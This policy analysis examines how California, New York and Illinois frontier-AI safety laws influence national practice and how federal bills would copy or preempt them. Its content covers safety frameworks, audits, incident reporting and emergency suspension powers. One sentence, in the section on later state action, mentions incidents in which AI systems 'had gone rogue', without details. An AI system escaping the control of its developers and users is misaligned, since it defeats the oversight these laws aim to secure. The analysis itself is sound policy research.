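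## Can a few large states set the rules for the whole country?

About one in five Americans lives in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with laws on frontier models. Those laws probably affect how developers behave in every state, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Large states have less power over chatbots, which can behave differently in different places, and very little over data centers, which companies can build elsewhere.

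### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers did not want to give up such a large market. Congress later let other states adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones, and in 1990 it brought the national limits closer to California's.

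Legal scholar Anu Bradford later worked out when the European Union can have the same influence, which she called the Brussels effect. Three of her conditions matter most here: the market must be too large for companies to leave, the government must be able to enforce its rules, and making separate versions of a product must cost more than following the strictest rule everywhere. Bradford also notes that the target of a rule must be unable to move away, so rules that protect consumers spread more easily than rules on investment.

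When a company follows one state's rule everywhere, it can affect whether other states pass the same law, though this isn't diffusion in itself. In a hypothetical example, a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit in the United States, spread evenly over the population, with about $75 million coming from Illinois and $3.5 million from Wyoming. If either state alone required a $5 million yearly audit, the developer would pay for it to stay in Illinois but would be better off leaving Wyoming. Once Illinois requires the audit, Wyoming can require the same one at almost no extra cost to the developer. A large state's law can therefore let small states copy it without driving the developer away, but it also gives them less reason to, since the audit will happen anyway.

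### A model, a chatbot and a data center

Frontier models meet the condition about separate versions almost automatically, because the main duty in the state laws is to publish a document on how the developer manages catastrophic risks, and a company gains nothing by hiding that document from readers in other states. Leaving the market is also difficult. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model operating "in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer would have to cut off its New York customers to avoid the law.

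Enforcement is the weakest of the three conditions. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue. These companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

A company can adjust its chatbot to the user's location and show New York's three-hour reminder only to users in New York, so the state has little influence over what people see in Ohio. Some companies may still show it everywhere, because that is simpler and they sometimes get a user's location wrong. But people in other states depend more on their own legislatures for this kind of protection, which may be one reason so many states copied the chatbot laws.

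A large market gives a state almost no power over data centers, because a company can build in Pennsylvania and still serve New Yorkers, with no reason to apply New York's limits there. A large state's strict rules on data centers therefore mostly change where companies build them, while its strict rules on AI models can change how developers behave nationwide.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

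Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on model size without enough attention to whether a system was used in high-risk settings. A working group he convened then recommended more transparency, and he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

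The table compares the four measures. The information on SB 1047 comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The rest comes from the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York amendments and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
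|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified models | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Optional | Required yearly from 2028 |
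| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, created a state board for frontier models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The three enacted laws do none of this. They require developers to disclose how they manage risk and to follow their own frameworks, but let developers decide most of what those frameworks contain.

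The states almost certainly copied from one another. Under all three laws, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, a detail that three legislatures are unlikely to have thought of separately. New York's findings repeat, almost word for word, a sentence from California's about frameworks that developers had already published voluntarily. The 10²⁶ threshold is weaker evidence of copying, because it comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

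New York and California require nearly identical frameworks, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical. Both laws list the same ten topics, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also added a statement of the company's ownership, fees to fund the office that enforces the law, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

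Illinois took the 72-hour deadline, ownership statement, fees and higher fines from New York, and the whistleblower rules from California. Both the Illinois law and California's SB 53 require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as going beyond California's law. The Illinois bill's text sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours, not the 15 days CSIS gives.

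New York's original bill required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers, and covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones. It lost all three provisions as it moved closer to California's law, SB 53. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul can't have been responding to evidence of how SB 53 worked, because it did not take effect until January 1, 2026. She may have wanted New York's law to match California's, or she may have been responding to companies that wanted this.

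The main addition in Illinois is an audit requirement. SB 53 also included one for part of the summer of 2025, before legislators removed it. The Illinois law requires a developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

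No fourth state is known to have enacted a law of this kind by early December 2026. CSIS describes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, neither of which had passed by June. California went further on September 9, when Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a registry of them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws regulate who may carry out audits but don't require developers to have one. Illinois may have encouraged California to pass them, but both bills dated from 2025. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also revived parts of SB 1047 by executive order that month, amid alarm over incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Those incidents concerned other states too, so any later laws there may be responses to the incidents as much as to California's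 example.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls this kind of spread "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) defines the term as states "helping establish a shared direction through a common framework". Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, would prefer a national law, but until there is one, he wants states to pass matching laws that create a de facto national standard. He lists three core elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He also warns states against "policy creep" and against trying to manage national security risks.

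Lehane's plan differs from the California effect, in which one state's strict law is enough to change what companies do. His plan depends on states copying one another, and OpenAI helps choose what they copy. In an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he compared it to the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. A shared template may also discourage stricter laws. One state's law cannot prevent another state from going further, but companies can accuse legislators who try to do so of creating a patchwork.

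Anthropic appears to want each state to go further than the last. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, infers this strategy from the company's endorsement of SB 53, its later backing of stronger bills in New York and Illinois, and its current support for a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. The Illinois law fits both companies' strategies, because it went beyond the two earlier laws and OpenAI endorsed it anyway. The two companies' responses to a bill that went well beyond the Illinois law would show more clearly how they differ.

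OpenAI's position has also changed. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI wanted companies to follow federal and global guidelines, with California providing a model for other states. It had opposed SB 1047. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico that OpenAI had also worked to weaken SB 53 and pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Lehane himself said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

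Calvin said he had expected OpenAI to fight the audits in Illinois and was pleasantly surprised that it did not. By September 2026, OpenAI was supporting four more California bills, including the two on auditors.

Other critics disagree about whether these laws do too little or too much. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but wanted stronger risk thresholds and rigorous outside evaluations, according to Fortune (2025). Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could not afford to follow 50 sets of rules. States have reduced that problem for frontier models by copying one another's laws, and the revenue threshold exempts startups from most of the duties. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly objected that California's auditing laws would create a state-specific system while national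 and international standards were still developing.

### Do companies follow these laws everywhere?

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard" because the developers operate in those states and in the rest of the country. The inference is reasonable, but the firm does not examine what any company has done.

Whether a few large states can set the rules for the whole country probably depends on the duty involved. Anyone in Ohio can read a framework or an audit summary that a developer publishes for California or Illinois. But reports of serious incidents go to state agencies, and California exempts those reports from its public records law, so officials in Ohio may never see them. Ohio's attorney general also can't sue a developer for breaking California's law.

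When a company behaves the same way everywhere, the reason may be its own policy or European Union law (the Brussels effect) rather than state law (the California effect). According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and a press release on the California State Senate website describes the bill as codifying those commitments. The EU also regulates the same companies, and CSIS finds that EU rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any state law.

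California's law may matter most when a company wants to abandon a voluntary promise. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can fine a developer that ignores its framework or misleads the public about following it. The framework covers the company's frontier models wherever people use them, so people in other states would benefit too.

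A good test of California's influence would compare the frameworks that developers published shortly before and after SB 53 took effect, especially those of companies that had published little before. Changes that neither European law nor the company's earlier plans required would be evidence of that influence. The Illinois audits should provide a clearer test in 2028, because few developers are likely to publish a yearly compliance audit unless a law requires it.

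### Governing people who can't vote on it

If companies follow these laws everywhere, three legislatures are making decisions for the roughly four in five Americans who can't vote in those states. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for the AI investor Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should regulate only harmful uses within their borders. They contend that the costs many state AI bills impose on the rest of the country far outweigh the local benefits.

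The Constitution puts some limits on such laws. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against other states' businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. But a law's effects on other states aren't enough by themselves to make it unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere.

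The democratic objection is also stronger against bans on releasing models than against disclosure requirements. Requiring companies to publish a safety framework costs a few large firms money but takes nothing away from a user in Ohio. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have let California keep a product from the whole country.

Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress, which voters in every state elect, can replace these laws at any time. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires audits. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate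 risks*).

But a federal law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a minority can block one even if most voters want it. Congress's inaction is therefore weak evidence of whether people in other states accept California's rules or would prefer to have none.

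## Does Congress copy state AI laws or override them?

The main federal AI bills of 2026 copy most of their requirements from the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois, and several would also bar states from imposing similar requirements. None is known to have become law by early December.

### A ceiling, a floor or no federal law

Congress overrode stricter state limits on junk email. In September 2003 California passed a law to ban unsolicited commercial email and let recipients sue the senders. More than 30 states already had laws on commercial email, with differing requirements. That December Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies email people until they opt out, an approach some states already used. The act displaced most state rules written specifically for commercial email but left in place those against false or deceptive messages. It took effect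 on January 1, 2004, the day California's ban was due to start, so California never got to test its stricter rule.

The federal minimum wage is a clear example of a floor. Massachusetts passed the first state minimum wage law in 1912, for women and minors, and other states followed. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum of 25 cents an hour and let states require more. About 30 states now do, so state policy kept spreading after Congress acted.

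Congress may also do nothing, even when every state has acted. Since 2003, California has required companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to pass such a law, but there is still no general federal one, only rules for particular industries such as health care. Bills for a national standard kept stalling, partly because of disagreement over whether to override stricter state laws. The state laws may also have reduced demand for a federal one, much as local smoking rules could reduce demand for a state law.

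### Can anyone predict which state policies become national?

Connor and Clauset tried to use a state policy's early history to predict whether it would become national. They collected 170 state policies, 81 of which later became national through Congress, a court ruling or an executive order. For each policy they recorded 40 yes-or-no characteristics, including its subject, its era, the region where it started, and whether the early adopters were among the richest, most urban or most liberal states. They fitted models to three-quarters of the policies and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits.

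A logistic regression predicted the outcome correctly 57.3 percent of the time. Guessing that no policy would become national would have been right 52.3 percent of the time, so the regression got only eight or nine more of the 170 policies right. A random forest, which can detect more complicated patterns, did about as well.

The five strongest predictors in the random forest were:

- The policy concerned prisons and corrections.
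- It concerned health.
- The first state adopted it in 1980 or later.
- The first state to adopt it was in the South, which made a national policy less likely.
- The first five adopters included California, New Jersey, Oregon, New York or Connecticut.

A model with only these five was right 51.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. The health result also rests on just two federal laws. Nine of the 14 health policies that started after 1980 became national, all through the Affordable Care Act or the health privacy law HIPAA. A broad federal AI act could likewise make several state policies national at once.

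On average, 24.8 states had adopted a policy before it became national, but the numbers for individual policies were spread almost evenly between 1 and 49. If the spread were exactly even, about 6 percent of these policies would have become national after three or fewer states had adopted them. It would therefore be unusual, but not unheard of, for Congress to act on frontier models after only three states have.

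Connor and Clauset had more success with timing. Using only the dates of the first few adoptions, their growth model gave reasonable forecasts for same-sex marriage and for limits on the sale of methamphetamine ingredients, though they already knew that both had become national. For two policies whose outcome was still open, legal recreational marijuana and "stand your ground" self-defense laws, the model's median dates for national action were between 2023 and 2025. Neither had led to national action by the end of 2025. This doesn't refute the forecasts, which left substantial room for later dates, but the model assumes that every policy eventually becomes national.

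A bigger limitation of the study, when applied to Congress and AI, is that it treats all federal action alike. It would count both the CAN-SPAM Act and the federal minimum wage as state policies that became national, even though the CAN-SPAM Act overrode stricter state rules and the minimum wage did not.

### From a ten-year freeze to an executive order

Congress's first major attempt at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without copying any of their rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have covered most laws that limit or regulate AI models and automated decisions, but not laws that make AI easier to use. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Negotiators tried shortening it to five years, but their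 deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, also voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the final version left it out.

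President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list could lose part of their federal broadband funding. The order also called for a legislative proposal to Congress, because a president can't preempt state laws by executive order. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition five months earlier, so a state that lost money could argue that Congress had never authorized it.

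In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a federal AI law. The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave alone general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a wide-ranging bill around the same time, but the first bipartisan attempt at a federal law came in June.

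### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The sponsors acknowledged copying from state laws, which researchers usually have to infer from dates and wording. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work". *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, states that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws.

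The table compares the duties in those laws with the duties in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that the same sponsors introduced in July. It uses the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the draft and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill.

| Duty | State laws that have it | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
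| Publish a safety framework | All three | Yes | Yes, with federal minimum requirements |
| Publish a report on each new model | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | All three: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| Outside audit of compliance | Illinois, yearly from 2028 | Yes, every six months | Yes, yearly |
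| Outside judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Yes | Only for the largest developers |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | California and Illinois | Yes | None listed |

The reporting deadlines are the best evidence of copying from a particular state, because California's law also sets them at 15 days and 24 hours. Both federal texts also use the states' computing threshold, but that threshold came from an earlier federal order. The copying had little to do with the state laws' results, because California's law had been in force for only five months when the draft appeared, and the governor of Illinois had not yet signed that state's bill.

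The federal texts go beyond the state laws mainly in how they use auditors. Under the June draft, private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed the rules. In Illinois, auditors check only compliance. Virginia's legislature considered licensing such organizations in 2026 but chose a study instead.

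In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law that "specifically" regulates the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people sell and use AI, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. The Trahan office's document names two California laws that the draft would have preempted without creating a federal equivalent. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would have preempted only in part, requires large companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.

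Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it. California's frontier law would have lost its force either way. The two differ only in whether Congress replaces the state law with a similar duty, and even if it does, states can no longer make that duty stricter. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling".

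The line between developing a model and offering it to the public would also have caused disputes. A state can require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human without affecting the underlying model. But if the state requires the chatbot to refuse romantic role-play with minors, the company may have to retrain the model, and could argue in court that the law regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to create this kind of uncertainty for chatbot laws.

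A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, rejected preemption altogether, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### From the FRONTIER Act to the SAFE AI Act

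The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause before introducing the bill on July 23. The clause would bar states and localities from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. California's rule on training data would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might also survive.

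The July bill may override state laws for longer than the June draft would have. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject. The office's summary of the July bill mentions no end date. The summary also says the clause bars "new" state duties but names the three existing frontier laws as its target, so a court might have to decide whether those laws would remain in force.

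The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government a power that none of the three states has. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days on a full one, and the 90-day suspension could be renewed. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day. A developer subject to the ceiling would therefore face stricter rules than any state imposes now, at least in an emergency.

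Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

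By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The senators had not published the text, so it isn't clear which state laws it would override.

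That same month, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to set strong minimum standards and let states go further. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with "weaker federal standards". They also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, which it mostly doesn't do under the state laws.

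Two proposals released on November 19, after the midterm elections, moved closer to the coalition's position. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Like the state laws, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would add emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards.

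Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would apparently also let states keep stricter laws. If so, the main Democratic sponsor of the ceiling has abandoned it, but the exact wording will matter, as the dispute over "federalizing" showed.

Neither proposal was a complete bill by mid-November, and any bill Congress hasn't passed will expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027. Leaders could still attach AI language to a year-end bill, as they tried to do in 2025. The next Congress would face much the same obstacles. Trump, who wants preemption, could veto a law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further, while Democrats could use the Senate's 60-vote rule to block one that overrides stricter state laws. A similar dispute has stalled a national data breach notification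 law for two decades.

### Why data center rules mostly escape

The December 2025 order directs White House advisers to write a proposal to Congress that does not preempt state laws on child safety, states' own use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure" (except through general permitting reforms). The March framework similarly calls on Congress not to interfere with state zoning authority over AI infrastructure.

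The order doesn't explain this exemption, but one reason may be that the White House's argument for preemption, that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it crosses state lines, hardly applies to a building in one county. Zoning is also among the oldest local powers, and many members of Congress would defend it whatever they thought of AI. Politics probably mattered too, because a federal override would have angered many of the president's own voters. Opposition to data centers is strong in Republican areas, as the November 2026 ballot measures later confirmed.

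The exemption applies only to the proposal for Congress, not to the litigation task force or the funding threat, although a county moratorium is hard to describe as an AI law. "Permitting reforms" could also cover a lot, such as a federal deadline for all construction permits, which would affect a county that wanted to pause data centers for a year.

Later federal action has mostly concerned the federal government's own permits. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that shortens environmental reviews for energy projects and requires fewer of them, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). Faster federal reviews do not override county zoning codes, but they could affect how moratoria spread, since new power supplies would make more counties attractive to developers. An earlier order, from July 2025, told agencies to offer sites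 for data centers on federal land, where local zoning has much less force.

The House bills would not override local moratoria on data centers either. The FRONTIER Act's clause applies to counties and cities, but it overrides only rules on how developers handle catastrophic risk. Any of these bills could override New York's law on frontier models while leaving the state's pause on data centers in place.

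### Do federal threats stop states from acting?

Congress can influence states without passing a law. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) found in *Top-Down Federalism* that states were more likely to adopt antismoking laws after more congressional hearings and bills on smoking, chiefly where legislatures were professional and advocates were strong. A national debate can draw attention to a problem and supply arguments that state legislators reuse.

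California, New York and Illinois fit this description, and all three passed frontier laws while Congress was debating AI. Hochul signed New York's about a week after Trump's order. But much of the debate over AI was about stopping states from regulating it, whereas the smoking bills proposed new restrictions. The preemption fight also can't have started the states' work on frontier models, which began earlier, with California's SB 1047 in 2024.

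Brennen suspects that federal threats instead helped reduce the number of states passing AI laws in 2026. Legislative calendars explain less than half of that drop. The best evidence that threats explain some of the rest comes from Virginia. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money influenced legislators there to hold back, even though Democrats had just gained full control of the state government. Virginia's decision to study licensing AI auditors instead of starting to license them may be an example.

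The threat of losing federal money influenced Virginia even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for listing onerous laws. Without a list, legislators couldn't know which bills would put that money at risk, so the delay may have discouraged a wider range of bills than the list would have. MultiState also describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Yet legislators of both parties introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. Introducing a bill doesn't put federal money at risk, so we expect threats to reduce the number of laws passed before they reduce the number of bills introduced.

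Comparing laws by subject is a better test of whether the order deterred states. If it did, laws on subjects it exempts, such as protecting minors, should have kept spreading while others slowed down. In the first half of 2026, chatbot laws, most of which protect minors, spread to nine more states, while no state copied Colorado's law on high-risk decisions. This is consistent with deterrence, but Colorado's law had already failed to spread in 2025, before the order.

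Comparing states by party gives the theory less support. Pressure from a Republican president should affect Republican legislatures most, but among states with a legislative session in 2026, Republican-controlled ones were about as likely as Democratic-controlled ones to have passed an AI law by July. Republican legislatures may have responded to the pressure by passing milder laws, which this comparison wouldn't show.

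Litigation is also hard to separate from other pressures. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law for criticism, and Colorado repealed the law five months later. But xAI had sued in the meantime, and the state's governor had wanted changes since 2024. A company with enough money can challenge a state law without waiting for the Justice Department, so some of what looks like federal influence may come from the industry.

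### What does a patchwork cost?

Supporters of preemption argue that companies waste money complying with different rules in each state, and that small firms suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the case for a single federal baseline that would reduce fragmentation. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

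Only three states had frontier-model laws when Peters spoke, so 50 different regimes were a forecast. The burden of a patchwork depends less on the number of laws than on whether a company can comply with all of them at once. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk, meets the deadlines in all three states. A chatbot that reminds users it is not human, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, meets the required intervals in all 11 states that set them.

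Compliance costs rise when states define the same term differently or require separate paperwork, such as the ownership statements that New York and Illinois collect. This is a more serious problem for laws on hiring, lending or health insurance, which can apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. But most of those laws govern how people use AI, so the House bills would leave them in place. The bills would preempt the state laws that vary the least and that only a few very rich companies have to follow. The patchwork argument is therefore a weak reason for these bills. The sponsors' other argument, that catastrophic risks cross state lines, is better, but it justifies a federal minimum standard as well as a limit on what states can require.

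Defenders of state laws often argue both that the laws are converging and that Congress can learn from state experiments. These arguments partly conflict, because Congress cannot compare different approaches if states pass the same law. States also need time to run experiments. If Congress had enacted a three-year freeze in early 2027, it would have lasted until 2030 and prevented Illinois from starting its audits in 2028.

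Even so, frontier models are poorly suited to state experiments. When a developer changes its testing to satisfy Illinois, the change affects every state, so there is no unaffected state to compare with Illinois. Chatbot and hiring rules are better suited to such experiments.

The stronger argument against a federal ceiling on frontier AI rules is that Congress may be slow to update it. Three states enacted frontier laws in less than a year, the last stricter than the others, while Congress passed none. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation, which might keep the rules current, but states would have no remedy if those officials chose to do little.
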